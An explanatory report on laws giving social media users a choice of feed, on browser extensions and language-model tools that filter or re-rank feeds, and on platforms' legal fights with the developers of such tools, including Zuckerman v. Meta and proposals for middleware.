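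In *My feed, My Way*, the media release issued with the draft, Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells said platforms would have to notify new and existing users and ask about their default feed. Users could opt in to personalised recommendations, or opt out and see posts from the friends and creators they follow. Wells said platforms would also have to "respect that choice". The choice would be for users over 16, because Australia has barred younger children from holding social media accounts since December 2025.

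According to the Australian Government's transcript of the press conference launching the draft, a journalist asked Wells about companies in the EU that technically comply but make the non-profiled feed unpleasant to use. Wells replied that Australia would be different because a pop-up would ask people which feed they wanted, and they could change their answer as often as they liked. Another journalist asked what would stop a platform from removing useful functions such as messaging from the alternative feed, and she named no specific safeguard. The Dutch case suggests that this matters, because people may abandon a feed that cuts them off from their messages even if the app remembers their choice.

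The rules will also have to settle what happens to someone who closes the notification without answering. Wells called the choice "neutral", but the app still has to open on some feed, and that feed will be the default for everyone who ignores the question. There may be a great many of them, since most people in the main slider experiment by Hsu and colleagues never touched the slider. The Greens had favoured a stricter version in which platforms would need people's explicit consent before showing them algorithmic content, according to Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*. That would have settled the matter in favour of the following feed. (Whether governments should be choosing defaults for people is a question about paternalism more than about the wording of rules.)

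The Australian government's description of a following feed specifies which accounts the posts come from, but not how a platform orders them, as GeekRadar notes, or what data it collects. X's ranked Following feed would therefore seem to satisfy the Australian plan but not the EU's Article 38. A list of the day's most-liked posts would seem to meet Article 38 but fall outside the Australian plan.

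In the September draft, failing to provide a required tool breached the whole duty of care, so it carried the same maximum penalty as failing to deal with seriously harmful material. The government had proposed a maximum of A$109.2 million. The Greens' amendments raised it to that amount or 5% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The 5% is greater for any company with a turnover above A$2.184 billion, and it comes to billions of dollars for the largest platforms. A court decides the penalty in each case. People can also sue platforms for damages themselves. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that this right was part of the deal with the Greens. Someone whose feed kept changing back might find it hard to show that this had harmed them.

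Wells has announced a 12-month transition for the duty of care. In the draft, the 12 months ran from the bill's royal assent, so the duty should begin around the end of 2027.

The Act's critics have mostly objected to its provisions on harmful content. Taylor called it "a blank check for political censorship", and the American ambassador, David Brat, said that vaguely defined harms backed by such large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech. Neither objection has much force against the feed choice itself, since switching to a following feed removes nothing from the platform. But it would be hard to repeal the harmful-content provisions and keep the feed choice, because the power to require the tools is a few lines within the duty of care.

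### New York, California and the First Amendment

Most American state laws on feeds apply to children and leave the choice of feed to parents. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, prohibits social media platforms from showing anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" unless a parent consents. The definition covers feeds that choose or order other users' posts using information associated with the user or their device. It exempts posts from accounts the user has asked to follow, so a teenager can still have a following feed without a parent's consent. Each violation can cost a platform up to $5,000. The state's attorney general proposed rules in September 2025, and the Act takes effect 180 days after the rules become final.

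California's SB 976, passed in September 2024, also requires a parent's consent for an addictive feed. Platforms must also give parents controls, including a setting that makes the child's default feed non-profiled and is on unless the parent changes it. At first the law applied only where a company actually knew a user was a minor. Under the statute, from 1 January 2027 companies must reasonably establish that a user is an adult before showing an addictive feed without a parent's consent. Adults may then have to prove their age to keep the feed they already have.

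Technology companies argue that such laws violate the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference. They say a platform that selects and orders other people's posts is acting like a newspaper editor, so a state can't forbid a recommended feed, just as it can't tell a newspaper what to put on its front page. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court accepted much of this argument, saying that compiling and curating other people's speech can itself be expression, even on a social media platform. But it explicitly did not address feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave, without applying the platform's own content standards.

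It isn't obvious which side of this line a real feed falls on, because most feeds do some of each. A platform that lowers the score of low-quality news is acting on a view about what people ought to read, which helps its case. A feed ordered by predicted watch time alone looks more like the kind the Court set aside. The companies' constitutional argument gets stronger the more they admit that the ranking expresses their own judgments, but in public they often say that the feed simply reflects what the user likes.

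NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law before it took effect. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, largely ruled against NetChoice in September 2025. The judges said that whether a personalised feed counts as expression depends on the facts about that feed, and that NetChoice hadn't shown the restriction to be unconstitutional in enough cases to strike it down altogether. They blocked only a separate rule about showing minors the number of likes on a post. In November 2025, Meta, Google and TikTok responded with separate lawsuits, in which each can present evidence about how its own feed works. The outcome will also matter in New York, which defines an addictive feed in nearly the same way.

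These decisions offer less guidance on laws that give adults a choice. A 2021 Florida law would have required large platforms, among many other things, to let users opt out of ranking and see posts in time order. The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, found in 2022 that this part was probably unconstitutional. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in *Moody* and sent the case back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the law might apply to, so the Eleventh Circuit's ruling is no longer a firm precedent. An opt-out for adults restricts a platform less than a ban on profiled feeds for minors does, because the company can still offer its own ranking to anyone who wants it. But a state can defend a law for minors as protecting children, and it has no equally strong justification for a law covering adults.

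### China's off switch

The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 17 requires companies to offer people either an option that doesn't target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn algorithmic recommendation off. If a user turns it off, the company must stop immediately. Companies must also let users select or delete the "tags" that describe them. Someone tagged as interested in gambling could, in principle, remove that tag and keep the rest of the personalised feed. The EU's Act has no equivalent, though Instagram voluntarily offers something similar with "Your Algorithm".

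Companies that refuse to correct a violation face a small fine of up to 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), though the authorities can also suspend their updates. The same rules require companies to promote "mainstream values" and to display approved information prominently, such as on home screens and in lists of trending topics. The off switch gives Chinese users some control over what companies do with their data, but it doesn't let them opt out of content the state wants them to see.

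### What each law gives the user

| Law | Off switch | Lasting choice | Default feed | Choice of ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Digital Services Act | Yes, a non-profiled option on the largest platforms | Ordered for Facebook and Instagram in the Netherlands; appeal pending | Platform decides | No |
| Australia, Digital Duty of Care Act | Planned: a following feed for users over 16 | Planned | Planned: platforms must ask the user | No |
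| New York and California | Not for adults | Not for adults; for minors, a parent decides | Minors get no profiled feed without a parent's consent | No |
| China, 2022 rules | Yes | Companies must stop at once; the rules don't say for how long | Platform decides | No, but users can delete tags |

These rules would have different effects for the user in the earlier example, who was tired of political quarrels. In most of the EU, she can switch to a non-profiled feed on a large platform, but she may have to switch again the next day. On Facebook in the Netherlands, she needs to switch only once. In either case, she could still see the quarrels if the non-profiled feed shows whatever is most popular. Australia's following feed would remove strangers' quarrels, but if the platform ranks that feed by predicted replies, her friends' quarrels will come first. A 15-year-old in New York would get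 much the same feed by default, but could lose it if a parent consented to recommendations.

A lasting choice may help users more than a longer list of options, because they have to select it only once rather than every day. The Australian notification would also save them from searching for the setting. However, if people can change their choice at any time, the platform can keep asking them to change it. Article 25 at least mentions this tactic. The Australian rules will need to deal with it as well, or people who choose the following feed may have to keep dismissing prompts to switch back.

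This user originally wanted to keep the ranking and give replies a weight of −1. None of these laws requires a platform to offer that. The EU's Article 27(3) comes nearest, since it gives users the right to choose among whatever ranking options a platform has, but the platform decides how many to offer. Unless some other law compels the platform to admit outside services, she will have to change the feed herself after it arrives.

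## How do browser extensions and other outside tools change a feed?

A user who is tired of political arguments can install a browser extension that finds posts containing them on her own screen and hides those posts or moves them down. Other tools work through her account, for example by unfollowing people for her. Still others collect posts in a separate app with its own feed.

### How an extension gets at the feed

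When someone opens X in a browser, X's server sends a batch of about 35 posts as data, and code on the page turns the data into a visible feed. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways an extension can change that feed. The simpler method is to find the posts after the page has loaded and edit the page. The other is to intercept the server's reply, hold it while a program reorders the posts, and pass the altered version to the page. The user then never sees the original order, but the developer has to work out how the site and its server exchange data. With either method, the user only has to install the extension and give it permission to change pages on that site.

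The simplest extensions hide whole parts of a site without judging individual posts. West's *News Feed Eradicator* replaces the entire feed on Facebook, Twitter and other sites with a quotation, while the rest of the site works as usual. Unhook can hide YouTube's recommendations on the homepage, beside a video and at the end of one, along with Shorts and comments. People choose which of these to hide, and can still search for and watch videos.

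More selective tools need a way to identify which posts to remove. Imbue's *Bouncer* (2026), an extension for X, lets users write filters in plain language, such as "rage politics" or "engagement bait". When a new post appears on the page, the extension sends its text and images to a language model along with the user's filters. If the model finds a match, the extension moves the post from the feed to a list of hidden posts and shows the model's reason beside it, so the user can check for mistakes and restore it. According to Imbue, the extension also saves each result so that it doesn't process the same post twice.

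An extension can also edit a post. *DIY-MOD*, presented in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025), lets someone with an eating disorder ask not to see food. It can then remove the food from a photo of a community event, leave the people in, and label the photo as modified. The user misses less than if the post had disappeared, but the photo no longer shows the event as it was.

### A language-model re-ranker, step by step

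Re-ranking a feed requires a score for each post, whereas filtering requires only a yes or no. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents an extension that re-ranks X's For You feed by up to 78 values, such as "Usefulness", "Cheerful" and "True friendship". Users pick the values they care about and give each a weight between −1 and 1.

When she opens X, the extension silently scrolls through the feed until it has about 70 posts. It sends their text, images and link details to the researchers' server, which uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate how strongly each post expresses each chosen value (0 for absent, 1 for weak, 2 for strong). The software then sorts the posts from highest to lowest by a weighted sum of these ratings. Platforms also rank posts by a weighted sum, but they use predictions about the user's behaviour instead.

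Suppose she gives "True friendship" a weight of 1 and "Usefulness" a weight of 0.8. With invented ratings, the three posts from the earlier example come out like this:

| Post | True friendship | Usefulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photos | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| A stranger's political quarrel | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| A council notice of a road closure | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |

This is the order she wanted, and the extension produced it without access to X's predictions of how likely she was to reply to each post. But the scale is so coarse that a small error can change the order. If the model had rated the photos 1 for friendship, their score would have dropped to 1.0 and the road closure would have come first. The model was right about whether a value was present 81.2% of the time when the researchers compared its labels with those of human raters. Some of the remaining error is probably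 due to how vague the values are, since the model's ratings were closer to the human average than a typical rater's were.

The process takes five to ten seconds on average, mostly because X is slow to send enough posts. It repeats when the user scrolls to a new batch. Research cited by Piccardi and colleagues suggests that people tolerate a wait of about two seconds and often give up or turn to something else after ten. Other re-rankers are faster. In an experiment Piccardi and colleagues ran on X, the first batch took about three extra seconds, and only 24 of 1,256 participants mentioned noticing. Later batches loaded while people were still reading. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested the political effects of five ranking programs on Facebook, X and Reddit in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They required each program to return its new order within half a second and kept the total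 delay to one to two seconds on most platforms.

The cost depends on the length of the posts and the price of the model. If a post and its instructions come to 1,000 tokens (the word fragments AI companies usually charge by) and the model costs 20 cents per million tokens, a batch of 70 posts costs 1.4 cents. Someone who loads 20 batches a day then spends about $8 a month. Grisha UA describes the cost of using *DetoxAI*, an extension whose users pay OpenAI or Anthropic directly, as "often pennies". But at the rate above, a developer who gave such a tool away to 10,000 people would owe about $84,000 a month. Imbue avoids paying another company for each post by running an openly available model, Gemma 4, in its own data centre.

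Developers can also use a cheap model for the easy posts and send only the doubtful ones to an expensive model. A post about football is easy to rule out as a political quarrel, but a sarcastic post about an election may need the better model. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026), which compares four systems of this type, stresses that this saves money only if the cheap model can handle enough posts without lowering quality too much.

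### Tools that act through the user's account

On Facebook, people can unfollow a friend without unfriending them. The friend's posts no longer appear in the feed, but the two can still visit each other's pages. Louis Barclay's extension Unfollow Everything, released in July 2020, unfollowed every friend, group and page at once, leaving the feed empty. Barclay found the result "near-miraculous", according to Boing Boing's *A Chrome extension let you bulk-unfollow everyone, until Facebook squashed it* (2021). The National's *Facebook bans Unfollow Everything extension that allowed users to clear their newsfeeds* (2021) reported that Facebook permanently blocked the extension and banned him.

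News Feed Eradicator also gives people an empty feed, but only in a browser where they have installed it. Unfollowing changes the account, so the feed should be empty on a phone too and stay empty after the user removes the extension. Unfollowing is also harder to undo, since they have to follow people again.

*A Taxonomy of Middleware*, from the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, lists Block Party as a privacy tool. The tool goes through a person's settings on several platforms and changes the ones she selects. This affects who can see or contact her more than it affects what appears in her feed.

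A tool can also change the feed by changing the behaviour the platform learns from. Imbue claims that Bouncer retrains X's ranking because X detects which posts the user no longer looks at. Imbue's estimates of how long this takes range from a few hours to two days. This is plausible, since skipping videos had an effect in the TikTok audit, but X may respond differently.

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, built an extension that does this deliberately on YouTube Shorts. Users list topics they want to see more of or avoid. If fewer than 6% of a user's videos over the past 48 hours match a wanted topic, the extension searches for that topic in a background tab, then watches and likes some of the results through the user's account. YouTube's software learns from this activity as if it were the user's own. Because the recommendations may take a while to change, the extension can also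 insert matching videos into the feed. It also removes videos on topics the user wants to avoid.

In a ten-day trial with 15 people, 49.3% of the videos that Compass users saw matched topics they had asked for, compared with 20.3% in the other group. The two groups saw about the same amount of unwanted content. The other group used an extension with the same filters, but that extension steered YouTube's recommendations only once when they added a topic. To steer them again, they had to press a button, which they did fewer than twice on average, and one person forgot the extension existed. The trial suggests that steering works better when people don't have to remember to do it. It doesn't show how much Compass improves on YouTube alone, because neither group used YouTube without an extension.

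If many people used such a tool, the simulated views and likes would probably make it harder for a video's creator and YouTube to judge its popularity.

### Separate apps

Other tools fetch posts, usually through an API, and show them in a separate feed outside the platform's page. Gobo, a research project that Barua and colleagues cite as early work, let people choose sources, filters and topics for a feed that combined several platforms. *Bonsai* (2025) uses a language model to build feeds on Bluesky. It turns a plain-language request into a list of sources and preferences, collects posts from those sources and scores them. The user decides how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the ranking.

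Tournesol recommends YouTube videos based on comparisons made by its contributors. It can suggest a video that YouTube would never have shown someone, as long as a contributor has rated it. Grayjay puts creators' posts from several platforms in one app, though the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure objects in its taxonomy that the app does this without the creators' consent.

An app that fetches posts itself doesn't have to accept the platform's selection, but it needs access to the posts. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) notes that API access is increasingly restricted. Extensions don't need an API, which helps explain why so many outside tools are extensions.

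The extensions with the most users are among the simplest. Unhook had 800,000 users on Chrome in March 2025 and a million by June 2026, according to the *Unhook* page on ExtScope, an index of store data. Bouncer had only about 10,000, but it was much newer.

| Tool | What it does | Users | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhook | Hides YouTube's recommendations | 1 million on Chrome, June 2026 | Available |
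| News Feed Eradicator | Replaces the feed with a quotation | 200,000 on Chrome, March 2026 | Available; updated December 2025 |
| Bouncer | Hides posts on X that match a description | 10,000 on Chrome, November 2026 | Available; updated November 2026 |
| Alexandria | Re-ranks X by chosen values | 269 people in two studies | Research tool |
| Compass | Steers and edits YouTube Shorts | 8 people in one trial, plus 7 with a simpler version | Research tool |
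| Unfollow Everything | Emptied the Facebook feed | None now | Blocked by Facebook |

### What an extension can't reach

An extension that re-ranks a feed has few posts to choose from. A batch of 35 posts is about 2% of X's pool of 1,700 candidates, and the 70 that Alexandria collects are about 4%. Suppose 34 posts in the pool are local news. If X's ranking ignored topic, a batch of 70 would contain one or two of them, and Alexandria could move those to the top. If X's ranking predicted that the user would skip local news, the batch might contain none. Moving posts down is easier, because the extension already has the posts it needs.

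Re-ranking can still change a feed considerably. Stray and colleagues re-ranked only the first 30 to 50 items, because they couldn't move a post from a later batch into one already on the screen. They also left advertisements and uncaptioned photos and videos in place. Even so, the two programs that only reordered posts moved them an average of about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50. The other three programs added posts from outside the feed, for example from 95 news organisations, so they weren't limited to what the platform had selected. But the researchers had to collect those posts separately, and their collection from Facebook stopped working for a time in late October 2024.

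Phones are a bigger problem, because people mostly browse social media on them and an ordinary browser extension can't alter the Instagram or TikTok app. Partial solutions include Unhook, which works on YouTube's mobile site in Firefox for Android, and Bouncer, which Imbue offers as an iPhone app. Barua and colleagues suggest that future tools could use a phone's accessibility functions to change what its apps display.

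Extensions also break easily. They find posts by looking for patterns in a page's code or data, so a redesign can stop a filter from finding them. One of the programs that Stray and colleagues tested changed feeds on x.com but not on twitter.com, and the team did not fix this until 16 days after starting. Small developers may struggle to test every version of every site. When someone complained in Mozilla's *Reviews for News Feed Eradicator* that an update no longer worked on mobile sites, the developer replied that he had never really been able to test on mobile.

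An extension that can change a page can also read it, including posts that friends have shared only with a limited group. Piccardi and colleagues advise researchers to tell participants what data the study won't collect, such as direct messages, but participants have to trust that promise. If the extension uses a model on a server, the posts also leave the user's computer. Alexandria sends them to its researchers' server for GPT-4o-mini to label, and DetoxAI sends text straight to the AI company the user has chosen. Imbue says that Bouncer collects no identifying data and offers a mode that runs a smaller model on the user's laptop. That mode also protects friends who never agreed to have their posts sent to Imbue.

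Better models should make local filtering more accurate. They already let people filter by tone or meaning, which a list of forbidden words does badly, and they may also help developers repair broken extensions faster. Falling prices would make it cheaper to judge every post. But a more elaborate model doesn't always judge better. Compass uses a quick method to compare descriptions of videos and topics, because asking a language model about every pair would take too long. On 408 pairs labelled by participants, the best version of the quick method scored 0.79 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed matches and false alarms, while the language model scored 0.75. The researchers had tuned the quick method's cut-off on the same pairs, which inflates its score, but it was at least competitive.

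However well a browser extension judges posts, it can't retrieve posts that X didn't send, and it can't work in a phone app that blocks it. A tool that simulates behaviour on the user's account can help with both problems, because the platform then changes its own recommendations, which should carry over to the phone. This works only as far as the platform's ranking responds to the simulated behaviour, and the company can change that ranking or close the account.

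## Can a platform stop people from using such tools?

Facebook got rid of Unfollow Everything, the extension that emptied people's feeds, without going to court. In July 2021 its lawyers wrote to the developer, Louis Barclay, and said he had broken the company's terms by automating actions such as "mass following and unfollowing". They told him to take the extension down, delete any Facebook data connected with it and promise never again to make a tool that interacts with Facebook or Instagram. They gave him 48 hours to respond. Facebook had also permanently disabled his accounts, including one he had used for more than 15 years.

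Barclay took the extension down even though thousands of people had downloaded it and researchers at the University of Neuchâtel in Switzerland were using it to study how the feed affects people's happiness. He lives in Britain, and he explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Facebook Banned Me for Life Because I Help People Use It Less* that he would probably have faced a British court, where he would have had to pay Facebook's costs if he lost.

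In a second letter, the lawyers offered him a chance to get his accounts back. He would have had to agree never again to offer anyone the software he had used to interact with Facebook and Instagram, and to pay at least $30,000 plus legal fees if he broke the agreement, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Complaint* (2024) in a later lawsuit. He refused to sign.

### Terms of service and computer-misuse law

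Facebook's terms prohibit people from collecting data automatically, interfering with its services or helping others break the rules. The company can sue a developer for breach of contract, and it told Barclay that one of its terms applies even to former users.

A platform can also use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US federal law against accessing computers without authorisation. The leading case for tools like these is *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks in one place. In December 2008 it started a promotion that, with users' permission, sent their friends invitations through Facebook. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its internet address, but Power switched to other addresses and carried on.

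The court held that breaking a website's terms doesn't by itself violate the Act. Before the letter arrived, Power could reasonably have thought its users' permission was enough. After the letter, it needed Facebook's permission too, and it broke the law by continuing without it. A lower court later ordered Power and its founder to pay about $80,000.

Techdirt's *Facebook Banning & Threatening People For Making Facebook Better* blames "an unfortunate reading" of the Act for killing Power's site. Power was a less sympathetic defendant than Barclay because its invitations went to people who hadn't asked for them. But the court's reasoning about the letter could also apply to tools that don't send anything to anyone. Facebook's lawyers seem to have had that reasoning in mind when they warned Barclay that they would treat any further activity on its services as "intentional and unauthorized access".

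The developer of a browser extension has a defence that Power lacked, because an extension runs on the computer of a user who is allowed to use Facebook, whereas Power connected to the site from its own computers. The Supreme Court also narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people don't break it merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. These are good arguments, but a developer may have to pay lawyers to make them. In 2020 Facebook threatened the maker of Friendly, a browser that let people search their feeds by keyword or put them in time order. Friendly said that its software collected no personal information and didn't interact with Facebook's servers.

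### Bans, blocks and closed APIs

A platform can also suspend a developer's account without going to court. In August 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, researchers at New York University who had refused to withdraw Ad Observer, an extension that collected the advertisements Facebook showed to volunteers. The extension can keep running after a ban like this, but the developer loses a personal account and has a harder time testing the tool.

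Companies can also change their pages so that extensions can no longer find the content they target. Facebook has done this to ad blockers by scattering hidden letters through the word "Sponsored" in its page code. Users still see the normal word, but a program searching the code for it won't find a match.

Tools that depend on an API are easier to stop. In early 2023 Twitter banned outside apps such as Tweetbot and Twitterrific, which many people used instead of the official app to read their feeds. It then ended free access to its API. Under the prices it published that March, $100 a month bought access to 10,000 posts. Someone who loaded 20 batches of 70 posts each day, as in the earlier cost estimate for a language-model re-ranker, would have used that up in about a week. Block Party, which automatically blocked harassers on Twitter, lost the API access it needed and became the privacy-settings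 tool described earlier.

### Zuckerman v. Meta

Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who had helped build Gobo, wanted to revive Barclay's idea. His Unfollow Everything 2.0 would let people empty their Facebook feeds and then refollow only the accounts they missed. Volunteers could also join a study in which the tool switched their feeds off and on in alternate weeks. He expected Meta to threaten him as it had threatened Barclay, so in May 2024 he sued Meta first, represented by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

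His main argument rested on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law best known for protecting platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Section 230(c)(2)(B) is a separate, rarely used provision for people who make filtering tools. It protects any provider or user of an "interactive computer service" from liability for giving others "the technical means to restrict access to material" of certain kinds. This includes material that the provider or user considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".

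In their *Amici Brief in Support of Plaintiff Ethan Zuckerman* (2024), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and two other civil liberties organisations argued for applying this to Zuckerman. To count as a provider, he needed to offer filtering software that connects multiple users to a server. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit held that Kaspersky, which makes security software, met this test because its customers downloaded updates from its servers. Zuckerman's users would also download updates from a server.

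His tool also had to restrict access to objectionable material. Meta said that it didn't, because people could still see their friends' posts by visiting their profiles. EFF replied that keeping posts out of the feed restricts access in the ordinary sense of the words. As for "objectionable", the Ninth Circuit held in a 2019 case, *Enigma v. Malwarebytes*, that the word isn't limited to sex and violence. On EFF's reading, users can decide for themselves what they object to, even if it is only their cousins' holiday photos. (The same court refused to protect a company accused of blocking a competitor's software for commercial reasons, so a developer who hid a rival's posts might lose the immunity.)

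This reading fits Bouncer, which hides posts that match a description. It less clearly protects Alexandria, which only reorders posts, though a post that drops far enough down is effectively hidden. It wouldn't protect the part of Compass that adds videos to a feed, and EFF accepts that the immunity doesn't cover features that don't restrict access.

Meta also argued that Section 230(c)(2)(B) doesn't block claims for breach of contract, citing cases in which people sued platforms for breaking their promises. EFF answered that those cases interpreted a different part of Section 230, and that if Meta were right, any platform could cancel the immunity by banning filters in its terms of service. EFF's argument seems better, since Congress said in the Act that it wanted to encourage technologies that "maximize user control". EFF points out that Chris Cox, who co-wrote the provision, said before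 it passed that new technology would help people "tailor what we see to our own tastes".

The court didn't decide any of this. Federal courts can rule only on actual disputes, and Meta called the tool "hypothetical" in a motion quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Sides With Meta In Fight Over Research Tool*. Meta argued that whether a program breaks its terms or the hacking laws depends on exactly how the program interacts with its servers, and that nobody could know this yet. Zuckerman had a detailed design but no working code, though he expected to finish the tool within six weeks of a favourable ruling.

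In *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley agreed with Meta and dismissed the case in November 2024 as unripe, meaning too early to decide. "The dispute must be about this tool, not a tool," she wrote. She also found that Zuckerman had no reasonable fear of being sued, because Meta had never contacted him about the tool and he had no connection with the people it had threatened before. She said she would have declined to hear the case even if it had been ripe.

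The first reason is fair, since writing the code carried no legal risk that Zuckerman could identify. The second is harder on developers. Barclay's tool did almost the same thing, so Meta's response to it is surely good evidence of how Meta would respond to a copy. The order doesn't quite require Zuckerman to release his app first, despite the headline of Techdirt's *Judge To Zuckerman*. He might be able to build the tool, show it to Meta and return to court if the company threatens him.

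Corley dismissed the case without prejudice, which leaves Zuckerman free to sue again, but he doesn't appear to have done so. The Knight First Amendment Institute's case page, *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, lists the lawsuit as concluded and mentions no appeal or new filing.

The law may since have become less helpful to him. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Corley's court, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued, according to Techdirt's *Section 230*. The lawsuits were against social media companies, not makers of filters. But if courts treat Section 230(c)(2)(B) the same way, a developer with a winning argument may have to spend longer in court before winning.

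### What a win would leave open

The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Attempt to Weaponize Section 230(c)(2)(B) Fails on Ripeness Grounds* that even if Zuckerman had won, Meta might still have been able to block the tool or stop people from using it. Zuckerman had asked the court only to declare the tool lawful and to stop Meta from suing him over it.

| What the platform can do | Example | Would Zuckerman's reading of Section 230 prevent it? |
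|---|---|---|
| Sue for breach of its terms | Threatened against Barclay | Yes |
| Sue under computer-misuse law | Power Ventures | Yes, if the claim is about filtering |
| Ban the developer's account | Barclay; Edelson and McCoy | Probably not |
| Block the tool or change the page's code | Power's internet address; ad blockers | No |
| Close or charge for the API | Twitter, 2023 | No |

Protection from lawsuits would still help. Developers can often repair an extension after a platform redesign, and volunteers may be willing to keep doing so. But few would risk a lawsuit from a company as large as Meta to give away a program.

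### The platforms' reasons

Meta has a commercial reason to dislike tools that empty the feed, since advertising brought in almost 98% of its $134 billion revenue in 2023. But platforms also have legitimate reasons for keeping outside software away from people's accounts.

Privacy is the most serious concern. Someone who shares a post with 50 friends hasn't agreed to let one of them pass it to a developer. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz on Facebook, and its developer collected data on as many as 87 million people, most of them friends of those who took it. In a 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and to supervise outside apps more closely. Facebook cited this settlement when it suspended Edelson and McCoy, but the Commission replied publicly that the settlement allowed exceptions for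 good-faith research.

A feed tool may need very little data. Zuckerman's would keep an encrypted list of followed accounts on the user's own device, and his study would receive only anonymous totals and survey answers. Barclay's server received one number from each ordinary user, the share of profiles the person still followed, so privacy doesn't explain Facebook's treatment of him very well.

Privacy and security risks are a better argument against a general right to run such tools, because other developers may be less careful. Goldman wondered why Zuckerman had combined a simple unfollowing tool with research software, when other researchers making the same legal argument might create serious risks of this kind. EFF replies that the immunity covers only filtering, so a developer who misused people's data would still be liable for that.

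Platforms also worry about scraping, the automated copying of data in bulk. A program that reads a friend list to unfollow everyone may look much like one that copies the list to sell it. This is a reason to limit how fast such programs can work, but it hardly applies to an extension that only hides posts already on the screen.

The security risk is greater, because an extension with access to a logged-in account may be able to send messages as well as hide posts. A dishonest company can also buy a popular extension and add malicious code in an update. Independent checks and narrower permissions would reduce these risks, though a platform can't easily tell which tools have these safeguards. Compass raises another problem even if its developers are honest, because it simulates views and likes, which YouTube has good reason not to want.

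Support costs are the weakest reason for blocking such tools. People may well blame Facebook when an extension breaks their feed, and a tool that unfollows 1,000 accounts sends Facebook's servers 1,000 requests. But Facebook already lets people unfollow those accounts by hand, and Zuckerman planned to space the requests out. A lifetime ban also seems excessive as a way to reduce support costs.

### What EU law offers a developer

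EU law has no equivalent of Section 230(c)(2)(B). The Digital Services Act's rules on feeds set out what platforms must offer their users but don't give outside tools a right to operate.

The Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies, lets a user authorise an outside service to receive the data she has provided or generated on a platform, free of charge and in real time (Article 6(9)). The rule covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, but not X, which the European Commission decided in 2024 not to designate under the Act.

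A developer could probably use this right to obtain the user's likes and the list of accounts she follows, which would help predict what she wants to see. But her friends' posts are not data she provided, so the developer might not be able to get the posts it needs to rank. The article also doesn't let a tool unfollow accounts for her or change what the app displays. Proposals to compel wider access would have to add those powers.

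An extension that alters the page itself may raise a copyright question. In *Sony v. Datel* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that software for cheating at video games didn't infringe copyright merely by changing values that a running game had stored in memory. The ruling helps extension developers, but it doesn't settle the question for web pages. In 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent a publisher's case against the maker of Adblock Plus back to a lower court to examine whether blocking ads had unlawfully altered protected code.

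Researchers have a stronger position. Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data to study risks to society. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its terms barred these researchers from collecting that data themselves. But the article covers only access to data, so it doesn't entitle researchers to switch off volunteers' feeds, as Zuckerman's study would have done.

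## What would it take for outside companies to do the ranking?

To rank people's Facebook or X feeds, an outside company would need access to the posts, a way to send its ranking back to the app, and enough income to cover its costs. Platforms control the posts and the app and collect most of the money. Since 2019, several writers have proposed opening the platforms to middleware, so that users could choose among rankings from competing providers.

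### Who proposed it, and why

Stephen Wolfram, who runs the software company Wolfram Research, proposed a version of the idea to a US Senate subcommittee in June 2019. Wolfram (2019) recalls in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* that he agreed to testify because people were proposing things that made no scientific or technological sense, and then decided he should suggest something that might work. In his testimony, *Optimizing for Engagement* (2019), he argued that nobody can usefully explain how a machine-learned ranking works inside or prove that it will never behave badly. He therefore wanted users to choose whom they trust to do the ranking.

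In *Protocols Not Platforms* (2019), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Techdirt founder Mike Masnick started from the problem that moderation angers some people whenever a platform removes a disputed post and others whenever it leaves the post up. His model was email, which runs on shared technical rules, called protocols, that any company can use. Someone who dislikes Gmail can switch to another provider and still write to the same people. Masnick wanted social networks to work this way, with many companies offering their own filters and interfaces. He admitted that Usenet, an early discussion network built on a protocol, was slow to change and never had an obvious business model.

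The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who led a Stanford working group that published its middleware proposal in November 2020, was more worried about democracy. He said in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) that large companies have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide which information to amplify or suppress. *The Future of Platform Power* (Keller, 2021) reports that his group compared the platforms' control over public debate to a loaded gun and asked whether it was safe to leave it on the table. Fukuyama told ProMarket (2020), a publication on competition policy, that middleware would work better than antitrust remedies. Middleware would add competition without splitting the network, whereas one fragment of a broken-up Facebook might come to dominate again because people join the network their friends use.

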